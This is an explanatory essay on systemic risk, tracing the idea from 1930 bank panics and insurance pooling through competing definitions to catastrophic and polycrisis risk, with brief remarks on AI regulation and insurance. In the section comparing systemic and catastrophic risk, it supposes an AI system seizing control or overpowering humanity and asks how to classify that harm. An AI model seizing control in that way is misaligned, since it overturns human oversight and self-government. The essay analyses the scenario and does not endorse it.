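# Systemic Risk: What It Means in Finance, Medicine, Nuclear Energy and Chemistry, and What It Implies for AI

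## Where the term comes from and the ideas it rests on

Systemic risk is the risk that a system people depend on stops working because failures in its parts are linked. The term comes from banking, where the parts are banks and the links are mostly the debts between them. Researchers and regulators have since applied it to pandemics, nuclear power, chemicals, online platforms and, in European law, the most capable AI models. They do not agree on a definition, but most distinguish a loss that stays where it happened, as in a fire, from a loss that is linked to many others, as in a bank failure.

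On 11 December 1995 an explosion and fire hit Malden Mills, a Massachusetts factory that made the fleece fabric Polartec. The Los Angeles Times, in *Work Resumes at Burned Textile Factory*, reported that 33 people were hurt and three of the site's nine buildings were destroyed, but part of the factory was running again in under two weeks. The Christian Science Monitor's *At Malden Mills, one good turn deserves another* reported that insurance paid three-quarters of the $400 million cost of rebuilding. The owner told the same newspaper, in *Loyalty Pays Off for Owner of Burned Mill*, that settling with the insurer had taken 18 months. Six years after the fire, the company filed for bankruptcy. Still, an insurer can pay a claim of that size because its other customers' factories are standing and their premiums keep coming in.

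The second case is Caldwell and Company of Nashville, which in 1930 was the largest financial holding company in the American South. Its leaders had lost heavily on the stock market and drained cash from the firms they controlled to cover the losses. The economic historian Gary Richardson describes what followed in *Banking Panics of 1930-31*. On 7 November Caldwell's Bank of Tennessee closed. Small banks in the region kept most of their reserves as deposits at larger "correspondent" banks, so when a correspondent closed, the small banks lost access to those reserves. Many banks also counted cheques still in the post as cash, so two banks could be relying on the same dollar. Scores of banks suspended business, depositors in those towns rushed to withdraw from the banks still open, and within a few weeks hundreds of banks had suspended. TIME, in its *Business & Finance* pages, counted 143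 banks that failed to open in a single fortnight. About a third of the suspended banks reopened within months, but most of the rest never reopened.

### The working vocabulary

In engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. For example, a one per cent yearly chance of a $10 million fire is an expected loss of $100,000 a year. An essay on infrastructure in the magazine Limn traces this formula to work on chemical plants and nuclear reactors.

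PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference guide, breaks the idea down further into hazard (a process or event that may do harm), exposure (the people and property within its reach) and vulnerability (whatever makes them easy to harm). At Malden Mills, the hazard was an explosion, possibly of a boiler. The exposure was the workforce and the surrounding buildings. The vulnerability included a sprinkler system that the blast knocked out. The harm depends on all three, so a boiler explosion in an empty field would do little damage beyond the boiler itself.

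The same terms apply to the banks. The hazard was a fall in share prices, and the vulnerability was a reserve made up partly of cheques still in the post. But a small-town bank's exposure was its deposit at another bank in the same system, so no survey of outside hazards would have found it.

A system is a set of parts that together do something none of them does alone. In 1930, for example, banks, correspondents and cheques together let a shopkeeper in one state pay a supplier in another. The system boundary separates the parts that count as inside from everything treated as outside, and where officials drew it in 1930 affected which banks they helped. Just over 8,000 American commercial banks belonged to the Federal Reserve System and nearly 16,000 did not. The leaders of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis thought they were responsible only for member banks and refused to help the rest.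 Their colleagues in Atlanta thought they were responsible for banking as a whole, so they encouraged members to lend to non-members and rushed money to towns with bank runs. The contraction slowed and recovery began in Atlanta's district, while hundreds of banks failed and unemployment rose in St. Louis's. Two districts are a small sample, but Richardson cites later studies that compared banks on either side of the district border and also credit Atlanta's lending.

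A system's boundaries are seldom this easy to see. In *Things are different today*, Renn, Lucas and colleagues (2017) complain that people discussing systemic risk are often confused about which system they mean. According to the *Limn* essay, the engineers' formula works only when the system has clear edges that somebody can manage.

The last term is externality, a cost that falls on people other than those whose choice caused it. Caldwell's leaders chose to speculate, and a depositor in another town who had never heard of them lost access to savings. Externalities are the usual economic argument for regulating systemic risk. A manager who bears only the firm's own losses has reason to take more risk than people outside the firm who could be harmed would accept, even if the manager calculates the risk perfectly.

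### Why linked losses defeat insurance

Ordinary risk management pairs insurance with safety rules, and its record is good. Renn and colleagues report that fatal accidents at work in Germany fell from almost 5,000 in 1960 to fewer than 500 in 2014. The method needs losses that are separate from one another and happen often enough to be counted. Fires meet both conditions. The International Code Council's *Non-residential building fires report* puts the American total at about 100,300 such fires a year between 2014 and 2016, with annual property losses of $2.4 billion, or roughly $24,000 a fire. Insurers can use figures like these to set prices, and safety officials can use them to check whether a new rule is working.

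Renn and colleagues class the failure of a single bank with a house fire, because deposit insurance and minimum capital rules deal with it well enough. The method cannot handle links between failures, and the arithmetic of insurance shows why.

*On Insurability and Transfer of Pandemic Business Interruption Risk* (Khanna, Fannin and Wei, 2021) gives the example of houses worth $100,000 each. Each has a 10 per cent chance of total loss in a given period, so its expected loss is $10,000. An owner who bears this risk alone loses either nothing or the full $100,000. If owners share their losses, the range of likely losses for each is much narrower, provided that one house burning doesn't affect whether another does.

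| Houses in the pool | Loss per house, not exceeded 95% of the time | Loss per house, not exceeded 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 10 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| 100 | $15,000 | $18,000 |
| 1,000 | $11,600 | $12,300 |
| 10,000 | $10,500 | $10,700 |

In the largest pool, a charge of $10,700 a house is enough 99 times in 100. Insurers sell that near-certainty. People usually credit it to the law of large numbers, which Khanna and colleagues suggest, half joking, would be better named the "law of low correlation". They rerun the pool of 1,000 houses with losses that tend to occur together, using a scale where 0 means the losses are independent and 1 means they are identical. At a correlation of 0.95, the pool resembles one of fewer than ten houses.

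Even much weaker links between losses limit how far pooling can reduce risk. If each house's loss has standard deviation σ (here $30,000) and any two losses have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss across n houses is σ√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ). When ρ is zero, this shrinks towards zero as the pool grows. When ρ is positive, it never drops below σ√ρ, however many policies the insurer sells. For 1,000 houses, it is about $950 if the losses are independent and about $9,500 if the correlation is 0.1, which is about the same as for ten independent houses.

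The formula does not depend on why the losses coincide. They may spread by contagion, where one failure directly causes the next, as among the Tennessee banks. They may also come from common exposure, where a single shock hits everyone at once, whether or not they deal with each other. The insurer faces simultaneous losses in both cases, but anyone trying to prevent them needs to know which cause is at work.

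Khanna and colleagues cite an industry estimate that interruptions from COVID-19 were costing American businesses with fewer than 100 employees between $255 billion and $431 billion a month. The country's home, car and business insurers together held about $800 billion to pay all future claims, so covering these losses in full would have used up that money in two or three months. Insurers also have too little data to price pandemic cover, because there were only a handful of pandemics in the past century.

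Insurers can manage some linked losses by spreading them over more territory. When a hurricane wrecks one coast, reinsurers, the firms that insure insurers, balance the loss against quiet years elsewhere. Richter and Wilson (2020), in *Covid-19*, point out that this fails when the loss is worldwide, as with a pandemic or with malware that spreads between connected computers. Insurers now raise the same worry about AI. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* quotes Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the broker Aon, as saying that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring AI agent, but not an upstream failure that produced a thousand losses at once.

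Linked losses can still become insurable over time. Private insurers long avoided American flood risk, so Congress set up a federal programme in 1968 to insure it. Better flood models later brought companies back. The number selling stand-alone flood policies rose from 49 in 2016 to 88 in 2017, though by then the federal government had been insuring the risk for about half a century.

### From the debt crisis to the AI Act

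*The emergence of systemic risk* (Özgöde, 2021) dates the idea to the 1960s, when Federal Reserve officials came to see the financial system as vital, vulnerable and their responsibility to protect. *The Emergence of Systemic Financial Risk*, also by Özgöde, credits the phrase to William Cline, an economist at a Washington research institute who studied the debts of developing countries. In the spring of 1982, a few months before Mexico asked to suspend its debt payments, Cline published a paper on whether the financial system would survive if such countries stopped paying. By 1981, the nine largest American banks had lent the debtor countries the equivalent of 227.7 per cent of the banks' capital, up from 188.2 per cent in 1977. Cline had earlier tried to predict which countries would get into difficulty, but now studied how large a shock the banks could withstand, whatever its cause. In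 the vocabulary above, Cline had moved from the hazard to the vulnerability. The book that followed in 1984 had "systemic risk" in its subtitle.

University economists were slow to adopt the phrase. Gerald Dwyer, writing in the Atlanta Fed's *What is systemic risk anyway* (2009), searched for it in the titles listed in EconLit, an index of economics publications. The earliest match he found was a 1994 review of a book by a World Bank economist. The search evidently missed Cline's book, so the date is unreliable, but Dwyer is still right that the term grew out of policy discussion and that people often used it without a precise meaning.

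Central bankers were using the term by the end of the 1980s in discussing payments between banks. In February 1989, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution that serves central banks, published a study of "netting", in which banks offset what they owe each other and pay only the difference. If one bank owes another $100 million and is owed $90 million, a single payment of $10 million settles both debts. Systemic risks were already a particular concern in that study. A committee of central banks led by Alexandre Lamfalussy examined the subject further in the BIS's *Report of the Committee on Interbank Netting Schemes* (1990), usually known as the Lamfalussy report. The committee found that netting could reduce the amounts at stake between banks, but could also concentrate the risk and so make one institution's failure more likely to undermine others. One of its minimum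 standards was that a netting system should be able to complete the day's payments even if the participant owing the most could not pay.

The first big extension of the term "systemic risk" beyond finance came in 2003. *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003) applied "systemic" to risks that affect health, transport, the environment, telecommunications and other systems on which society depends. It followed two years of work on large disasters by staff at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, against a background of severe storms, mad cow disease and the attacks of 11 September 2001. It excluded car accidents, for example, because each has only an isolated effect. It also set financial markets aside, although the term came from finance.

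*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces the term through European law. A 1998 directive aimed to reduce systemic risk in payment systems. Legislators became more interested in systemic risk after the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2010 the EU defined the term in the regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the financial system as a whole. The Digital Services Act of 2022 extended the term to very large online platforms and search engines, and the AI Act of 2024 extended it to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act uses the term better than the AI Act does. They argue that research on finance located systemic risk in the interactions between institutions, whereas the AI Act ties it to the capabilities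 of a single model.

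## Competing definitions tested on hard cases

Definitions of systemic risk differ over what has to fail, how the failures have to be linked and who has to suffer. Some require the collapse of a whole system, while others require a chain of losses or damage to the wider economy. A government might therefore rescue a bank under one definition and let it fail under another.

### The whole system breaks down

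One of the most quoted definitions comes from the economist George Kaufman and the lawyer Kenneth Scott. Their 2003 paper, *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?*, defines systemic risk as the probability of "breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to breakdowns in its parts. They look for correlation as evidence, meaning that most or all of the parts get into trouble together. In banking, that would be a cluster of failures in one country or several.

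Renn and colleagues object that lighting a match fits this definition. So do the death of a living being and the bankruptcy of a single firm, because in each case an entire system breaks down along with most of its parts. The match is a slightly unfair example, since Kaufman and Scott were writing about banks. But the bankrupt firm is a real problem for the definition, because a bank is itself a system of parts, and economists needed the term to distinguish the failure of one bank from the failure of the banking system. Sebastian Poledna, writing for the OECD, likewise warns against confusing systemic risk in finance with the risk that a single borrower defaults.

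Defining systemic risk as the breakdown of an entire system is also too strict, because it excludes the 2008 financial crisis, which made the term famous. Some credit markets froze that autumn, and Lehman Brothers, the fourth-largest American investment bank, went bankrupt. But no major payment, clearing or settlement system failed, according to John Taylor's *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* (2010). A usable definition has to include severe loss of function as well as total loss.

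### Chains of losses and shared shocks

Correlation shows that parts failed together, but not why. Kaufman and Scott found that some writers used "systemic risk" for any shock that hits most of the economy at once, whatever the mechanism. Others meant a chain reaction, which can start with a shock to a single bank. Bank A defaults on a debt to bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital, and B then defaults on bank C. Eddie George, then governor of the Bank of England, compared banks linked in this way to roped mountaineers, who can all fall when one does.

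Kaufman and Scott also describe a "reassessment shock", which can occur without any debts between banks. When one firm fails, investors look for other firms with similar assets. They cannot quickly tell which of these are sound, so they withdraw money from all of them and identify the sound ones later. A sound bank may run short of cash in the meantime.

Official definitions long favoured the idea of a chain of failures. In 1994, the BIS described systemic risk as the danger that one participant's failure to pay would cause others to default. A similar, well-known definition refers to a series of successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. Hacker and colleagues credit it to the law professor Steven Schwarcz, but Schwarcz's *Systemic Risk* (2008) quotes it from Kaufman, who had used it in the 1990s, and then proposes a different definition.

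Schwarcz's own definition has two steps. First, an economic shock sets off a chain of failures among markets or institutions, or a chain of significant losses to financial institutions. Second, capital becomes more expensive or harder to get. Schwarcz included markets because companies increasingly raised money by selling bonds and other securities to investors without going through a bank. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly defaulted. No company relied on it for loans, but the Federal Reserve feared that its trading partners would all sell at once and that some markets would stop working for days.

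This definition excludes matches, cars and ordinary bankruptcies. It also excludes normal market downturns, which Schwarcz calls systematic risk because they affect nearly every investor and cannot be avoided by diversifying. The line between these downturns and systemic risk is hard to draw in practice. Schwarcz quotes Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, as saying that what one person calls a market failure another may call a healthy if harsh outcome. A larger limitation is that the definition's second step, a rise in the cost of capital, applies only to finance. It is not what would make a shortage of ventilators systemic, for example.

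A definition that counts only chains of default may also cover very few cases. When Continental Illinois failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. None of them lost anything, because the government protected all of Continental's creditors. Kaufman and Scott cite a congressional staff study which found that 27 banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss at Continental, and none if creditors had lost ten cents. Kaufman and Scott conclude that there is little or no evidence that solvent American banks have failed because another bank did. Trouble did spread, but almost entirely to banks with similar exposures.

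Historians disagree about how much contagion contributed to bank failures during the Depression. Schwarcz cites Gary Richardson's finding that contagion and chains of illiquidity caused between a third and a half of the failures, and also a study in which Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason attribute most failures to the banks' own weaknesses. A definition of systemic risk should not depend on which explanation is right, because depositors lose access to their money either way. Common exposure therefore has to count as a link alongside contagion.

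### Harm outside the system

After the 2008 crisis, the G20 governments asked international bodies how to tell which firms and markets were systemically important. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the BIS and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, replied in *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). They defined a systemic event by its effects, as a disruption to financial services that results from the impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the "real economy" of production and jobs. The EU's 2010 definition, which Hacker and colleagues quote, is similar.

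The three bodies call externalities fundamental to this definition. Even if a fall in house or share prices makes people feel poorer and spend less, it counts only once it disrupts a financial service, for example by weakening banks so much that they lend less.

Renn and colleagues ask what makes a consequence "serious", how anyone would know beforehand that an event had the "potential" to cause it, and where the financial system ends. The OECD's 2003 definition calls a risk systemic if it affects the systems on which society depends. Here they ask how large the impact must be, how many people make up a society and how much those people must depend on the system. They see no plausible way to answer these questions.

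These are fair questions, but they also apply to Renn and colleagues' own definition. It holds that people face a systemic risk when a global system reaches a turning point and some of the futures they expect are, in their own eyes, catastrophic. Renn and colleagues accept that people will draw that line in different places. "Catastrophic" is no more exact than "serious", and any definition that mentions harm will need someone to judge how much is enough. The OECD's wording is still useful because it starts from what people depend on, so unlike the financial definitions, it can cover a water supply as easily as a bank.

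### Networks and tipping points

Researchers who study complex systems define systemic risk by its mechanism, so the same definition can apply in any field. Helbing (2010), in a paper for the International Risk Governance Council, described systemic risks as those that can trigger unexpected large-scale changes in a system or pose uncontrollable large-scale threats to it. *Globally networked risks and how to respond* (Helbing, 2013) defines systemic risk more specifically as the risk that failures in a network depend on one another and cascade, instead of being statistically independent. Helbing argued that strongly connected networks can fail this way even without an external shock. The idea has since reached policymakers. A later OECD chapter notes that some people call systemic risk "network risk", and it emphasises interactions and cascades, whereas the 2003 report emphasised which systems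 were at stake.

A definition of systemic risk should include dependence between failures, but dependence alone is not enough. In many car engines, a snapped timing belt lets the pistons hit the valves, which wrecks both. The failure spreads through connected parts, but the harm is limited to one stranded driver.

Other definitions rely on tipping points. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Defining Systemic Risk* (2009) describes a "phase transition" from one equilibrium to a much worse one, with self-reinforcing feedback that makes it hard to reverse. In a financial panic, for example, firms sell assets to raise cash, prices fall, and the lower prices force other firms to sell.

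Klaus Lucas, Ortwin Renn and their co-authors take the comparison with physics furthest. In their 2017 article, Renn and colleagues give systemic risks four properties. The risks are global, and they are highly interconnected, so their causes are complex. They are also non-linear, so a small extra push can have a very large effect once the system passes a tipping point. Finally, they are stochastic, meaning that chance helps determine which of several futures occurs.

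The model for this is a liquid heated from below, which organises itself into hexagonal rolling cells once the heating passes a threshold. Close to such a threshold, a system becomes extremely sensitive to random fluctuations, and if several new patterns are possible, nobody can predict which will appear. The molecules' interactions create a pattern that then constrains the molecules. Physicists and chemists have found the same behaviour in lasers and in some chemical reactions. They can describe it with a few variables because most details of the individual molecules stop mattering.

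Renn and colleagues argue that societies can break down in a similar way. Outside conditions change slowly until the system is unstable, and then a small event tips it. Before 2008, the slow changes included rising private debt and inequality, and the small event was the rapid series of dealings that ended in Lehman's bankruptcy. They also cite the sociologist Nicole Saam's 1999 simulation of military coups in Thailand. Each simulated person favours democracy or military rule, and the probability of changing sides depends on other people's attitudes and on shared conditions. The simulation produced patterns like those in the Thai data, where successful and failed coups interrupt periods of stability.

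Renn and colleagues call this type of model promising, and the evidence supports little more than that. A simulation can reproduce the general shape of a country's history even if its assumptions about the causes are wrong. Renn and colleagues acknowledge that people, unlike molecules, have beliefs and talk to one another, and that many critical transitions have nothing to do with systemic risk. The freezing of water is one example. A systemic failure can also happen without a tipping point. If all the hospitals in a country bought a drug from one factory and the factory burned down, the number of patients who went without would be proportional to the lost supply. The shared pattern is a good reason to watch for slow changes that precede sudden ones, but it can't be used to determine which risks are systemic.

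### How the definitions sort the cases

Read literally, the definitions give different answers on the hard cases, including the Tennessee bank failures of 1930.

| What the definition makes essential | A match or a car | One firm's bankruptcy | Traffic deaths | Tennessee banks, 1930 | The 2008 crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of an entire system, with correlated parts | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear, since many banks survived | No |
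| A chain of failures or losses that makes capital dearer or scarcer | No | Only if it starts a chain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disrupted financial services that could harm the real economy | No | Only if it disrupts finance | No | Yes | Yes |
| An effect on systems that society depends on (OECD, 2003) | No | Unclear | No | Finance set aside | Finance set aside |
| Interdependent failures in a network | Yes, if parts damage one another | Yes, if the firm is the network | No | Yes | Yes |
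| Global, interconnected, non-linear and stochastic | No | No | No | No, since it was regional | Yes |

Traffic deaths are the one case on which all the definitions agree, and none counts them as a systemic risk. Renn and colleagues report that the German figure fell from 22,000 in 1972 to 3,700 in 2014. (They call these accidents, but the numbers are so small that they must be deaths.) Many disasters kill fewer than 22,000 people, but one crash seldom makes another more likely, and the roads stay open. If a million cars had the same faulty brake part, their crashes would share a cause, and the first few would be evidence that more were likely.

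### Whether the system must be global

The Tennessee failures count as systemic under most definitions that cover finance, but not under the 2017 list of Renn and colleagues, because they were not global. That condition seems to come from the three worldwide dangers these researchers began with as examples: the financial crisis, climate change and a possible third world war.

Other writers do not require systemic risk to be global. Kaufman and Scott allow it to be domestic, and the IMF, BIS and FSB accept that an institution can be systemically important to a local economy. Renn and colleagues themselves mention that some non-global risks, such as industrial accidents, resemble global ones in important ways. *Systemic Risks from Different Perspectives* (Renn, Laubichler and colleagues, 2022), a later article by an overlapping group, characterises systemic risks by their complexity, uncertainty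 and ambiguity and by effects that spread outside the system where they began, but not by global reach.

Scale still affects the response. A region in trouble can get money, staff or supplies from elsewhere, but the whole world cannot. Renn and colleagues add that globalisation left national regulators dependent on financial forces they could not control, while international coordination remained much weaker. These are reasons to treat a global failure as harder to recover from than a regional one, but not as a different kind of event.

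### Taylor's complaint and the reply

Taylor's objection applies to all these definitions. Taylor reviewed the research after the crisis and concluded that there was "no clear operational definition and measure of systemic risk". Taylor meant a definition and measure good enough to decide whether a particular firm's failure would seriously damage the economy. Economists also argue about how to measure inflation and unemployment, but those arguments are minor by comparison.

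Taylor worried mainly about bailouts. If nobody can say what is systemic, any failing firm or its creditors can claim that the firm is, and a frightened government may rescue it. Creditors who expect a rescue then have less reason to check whom they lend to, which makes the next crisis more likely. A strict definition would set a limit on bailouts in advance.

Judgements of Lehman's bankruptcy differed widely. Taylor quotes Harvey Miller, who told Congress that Lehman was a prime candidate for "too big to fail" and that the government needed the power to use public money in such cases. Peter Wallison told a congressional panel that Lehman seemed to show that even in a panic, the failure of a major firm posed minimal systemic risk. Taylor blamed the government for having no predictable policy on whom it would rescue.

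Regulators largely admitted the problem. Most G20 members had no formal definition of systemic importance. The FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions* (2009), a companion document to the 2009 guidance, reports that six countries surveyed for that guidance declined to rank the factors that contribute to systemic importance, partly because they lacked formal definitions. But the IMF, BIS and FSB reached a different conclusion than Taylor did. They thought precise criteria would encourage firms to game them, and that a fixed line between systemic and non-systemic firms would miss threats, because more firms become systemically important when markets are in turmoil.

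One of Taylor's own examples supports them on the second point. Russia's default in 1998 affected markets around the world. Argentina's default in 2001 did not, although the world economy was in worse shape. Taylor attributes the difference to a clearer IMF policy on when it would bail countries out. Whatever the reason, a list of dangerous events or firms made in 1998 would have been out of date by 2001.

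Renn and colleagues reply that nobody needs a single standard definition. People can learn a concept from clear examples and extend it to similar cases, as children learn what a game is without a definition that covers both chess and football. They also see a political struggle behind the demand for precision. Taylor used the lack of a definition to cast doubt on intervention, while Christian Noyer, then governor of the French central bank, described systemic risk as the risk that regulation had failed to capture, and so as a reason to act.

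The reply works for researchers, who can study the 2008 crisis without agreeing on exactly what the concept covers, but it is much less useful to a finance minister who has a weekend to decide what to do about a bank. Miller and Wallison had the same model cases and still disagreed about Lehman. Reasoning from examples also requires explaining which similarities matter. Otherwise, the choice of examples decides the answer, as it did with "global". The disagreement has lasted, and *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, a research agenda, still calls for a shared language to describe how risk spreads.

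### A working test

It is possible to fix the questions without pretending that the answers need no judgement. The following test is a tool for comparing cases across finance, medicine, nuclear energy and chemistry. It is not a consensus definition, and several of the writers above would reject part of it. A risk is systemic if it meets all three conditions:

1. There is a named system with a function that people depend on, such as making payments or supplying a medicine.
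2. Something makes the failures of its parts depend on one another. It may be contagion, common exposure or amplifying feedback, in which responses to a loss cause further losses.
3. The harm would reach well beyond the first failure.

The test is close to Taylor's own outline of the concept, which consists of a large triggering event, a way for it to spread through finance, and serious damage to the whole economy. However, the test counts harm of any kind and does not require a large trigger. The sources conflict on whether the trigger must be large. One definition that Schwarcz quotes begins with a "modest economic shock", and a review of natural hazards, *Toward a framework for systemic multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment and management*, refers to subtle changes that bring down a system.

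Naming the system first resolves most of the hard cases. If the system is banking, a single bankrupt bank is one failed part, and its failure is systemic only if other banks are linked to it. A car's parts can wreck one another, but the failure harms only the people who needed that car. Traffic deaths fail the second condition. The bank failures of 1930 and the crisis of 2008 meet all three conditions.

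Harm to people who had no dealings with the part that failed first, such as the Tennessee depositors who had never heard of Caldwell, is a useful sign that the damage has spread "well beyond" that part. When many parts fail at once and none is first, the total harm can be compared with the harm that one of those failures would have done alone. What counts as "well beyond" is still a matter of degree, and a risk that is systemic for a town can be trivial for the country around it.

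The test does not measure probability, and it sets no minimum for deaths or financial losses, so a systemic failure need not be a global catastrophe. The test also does not meet Taylor's demand. It classifies the 2008 crisis as systemic without settling whether Lehman's failure caused it, and officials could not have used it to predict what that failure would do.

Slow damage fits this test badly. Climate change is one of Renn and colleagues' model cases, but it builds up from countless emissions, and no part of the system has to fail first. The test also misses harm from a system that keeps working. Hacker and colleagues want large-scale discrimination to count as systemic because it harms people collectively and can destabilise institutions. A lending system that unfairly refuses the same group of people everywhere may still process every application on time. Under this test, that harm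 would be systemic only if people depend on the system to lend fairly, and not just to process applications.

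## How systemic risk differs from catastrophic and global catastrophic risk

"Systemic" describes how a harm comes about, while "catastrophic" describes how large it is, though people often use "systemic" as a stronger word for "very bad". A failure that stops banks from paying one another for an afternoon is systemic but small. If a dam bursts and drowns a town, the loss is catastrophic even though every other dam holds. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg draw a similar contrast at the largest scale in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. Extinction by definition involves a massive loss of life, whereas researchers on global systemic risk also study worldwide harms that may be purely economic.

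The usual term for the largest harms is global catastrophic risk. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) define it as the risk of a catastrophic loss of life and well-being worldwide. They suggest the death of 10 per cent of humanity, about 800 million people today, as an anchor rather than a strict cut-off. According to the forum post *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets the threshold for "civilizational devastation" at the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. An economic collapse could therefore meet Bostrom's threshold even if few people died.

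### Sorting the hard cases

The table below uses the 10 per cent anchor for size. To apply the previous section's working test quickly and decide whether a harm is systemic, one can ask whether most of the victims would have been safe if the systems they relied on had kept working.

| | Less than a tenth of humanity dies | A tenth or more dies |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic: most of the harm comes through linked failures | A day-long outage of widely shared software; the 2008 financial crisis | An asteroid strike or nuclear war whose victims mostly starve; an AI system that seizes control through software that most institutions share |
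| Not systemic: most of the harm is direct | A factory fire | An asteroid large enough to kill most people outright; a single AI system that overpowers everyone by its own abilities |

The software outage is systemic because of common exposure. A faulty update could stop airlines, hospitals and banks on the same morning without any of them passing the fault to another. If engineers fix it within a day, most of the harm is delay and expense.

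An asteroid can belong in either row. A very large one would kill most people by blast and heat, however good the food system was. A smaller one might kill few people directly but throw up enough dust to ruin harvests, and exporting countries might then stop selling their grain abroad.

The AI case is harder to classify. In the simplest version, one system outmanoeuvres everybody who tries to stop it. The harm then comes from a single source, as it would with a human conqueror, and requires no chain of failures. But if the system succeeded because armies, banks and power companies had all come to rely on copies of it, their common exposure to it would explain much of the result. AI might also cause a catastrophe without seizing control, for instance if people gradually lost their influence to it. The classification depends on the route, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling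 for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that most warnings of human extinction from AI are vague about the steps that would lead there.

The size of the harm is also debatable. The table is based on the assumption that the AI system kills people on a vast scale. A takeover that killed nobody would fall below the anchor, though many people would still call a permanent loss of self-government a catastrophe. Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term "existential risk" partly because using it would require them to judge how bad each of such outcomes is compared with extinction.

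### Systematic risk, compound risk and polycrisis

Systematic risk, the market-wide risk that investors cannot diversify away, is easy to confuse with systemic risk. Analysts measure a share's exposure to it with beta, the covariance between the share's return and the market's return, divided by the variance of the market's return. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to fall by about 15 per cent when the market falls by 10 per cent. That can happen while every bank and stock exchange works normally. The fall becomes a systemic problem if, for example, many banks have borrowed to buy the same shares and all have to sell at once.

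Compound risk is the risk that several hazards occur together. ALLFED's *Systemic cascading and compound risks* gives the example of droughts, which often come with heat waves. The two may do more damage together than separately. If a drought and a heat wave ruin one valley's crops but people there can still buy food from elsewhere, the disaster is compound but not systemic.

A polycrisis is a set of crises in different systems that make one another worse. Systemic risk is something that could happen, often starting in one system, whereas a polycrisis is already under way in several. Writers have applied the term to the combined effects of COVID-19, the war in Ukraine and climate change. *Polycrisis and Systemic Risk* (Liu and Renn, 2025) traces it to a 1999 book by Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern, and its popularity to the 2023 meeting of the World Economic Forum in Davos. The paper finds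 the eight definitions it lists almost identical on the key features. But Stockholm Resilience Centre's *New study ahead of Davos use polycrisis but with care* (2026) reports that the word has several meanings, some of them in conflict, which could lead to very different decisions. According to the study, this is because "polycrisis" became a policy slogan before scholars had settled what it meant. Published definitions may well agree with one another more than everyday uses do.

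In *Synchronous failure*, Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) try to explain why crises coincide. They point to the growing scale of human activity, closer connections and declining diversity. These trends make three patterns more likely: pressure that builds slowly and is released suddenly, several stresses that act at once, and a failure that branches out through a network. Their case studies are the financial, energy and food crises of 2008–2009.

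### How the global system contributes to catastrophe

Researchers on systemic risk and polycrisis have mostly studied disasters smaller than a global catastrophe, while researchers on global catastrophe have mostly studied one danger at a time, such as nuclear war or pandemics. Arnscheidt and colleagues, most of whom work at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, combine the two lines of research. Their review article proposes a framework and contains no new data.

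The framework starts from the "global system", the worldwide network of economic, social, political and cultural relations, including the people in it and the materials they extract and move. Most people depend on this system, so its condition affects how almost any global disaster would turn out. One of the few exceptions is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in basic physics that nobody could survive. Arnscheidt and colleagues call the system complex, meaning that its behaviour emerges from many local interactions and nobody can predict it from the parts alone. A jet engine is only complicated, because engineers can largely understand it from its components.

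This is why Arnscheidt and colleagues give vulnerability as much weight as hazard. Early lists of global catastrophic risks listed hazards, such as asteroids and climate change, but left out how societies would cope. Arnscheidt and colleagues count much of exposure as part of vulnerability, since the two are hard to separate on a global scale. For example, air travel can turn an outbreak that exposes one city into a pandemic that exposes everyone.

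They describe four ways in which the global system contributes to catastrophe:

- **Hazards.** People within the system create many of the worst dangers, including nuclear weapons, climate change and advanced AI. Responsibility is often concentrated. Seventy-eight fossil-fuel producers account for more than 70 per cent of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, nine states have nuclear weapons, and a handful of companies lead in AI. Competition rewards what helps each company or state, even when it endangers everyone else.
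- **Amplification.** The harm can grow far beyond the direct damage. When the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, the lost trade cost billions of dollars. Human responses can also make things worse. Governments that restrict food exports after a price shock usually push prices up further. A nuclear war could cool the climate and starve people far from any explosion.
- **Vulnerability.** Closer connections, less diversity and greater reliance on technology leave people more open to large shocks. Air passengers doubled from 2 billion to 4 billion a year between 2000 and 2019. Food production increasingly relies on a few staple grains, companies and countries, and most people now depend on industrial farming to survive.
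- **Latent risk.** Some dangers stay dormant until conditions change. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but if the spraying suddenly stopped, temperatures would rise very quickly. Similarly, survivors of a global collapse might struggle to rebuild industry because earlier generations had used up the fossil fuels that were easiest to reach.

The argument about vulnerability needs the most evidence. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment in which someone ties together 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Each ladder is less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Trade similarly lets a country import food when it loses its harvest, but the country may go hungry if its suppliers fail too. Arnscheidt and colleagues accept that all three trends help with small shocks, but suggest that they also make global catastrophe more likely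 and more severe. That is plausible, but the article does not measure whether the extra danger from large shocks outweighs the protection against small ones.

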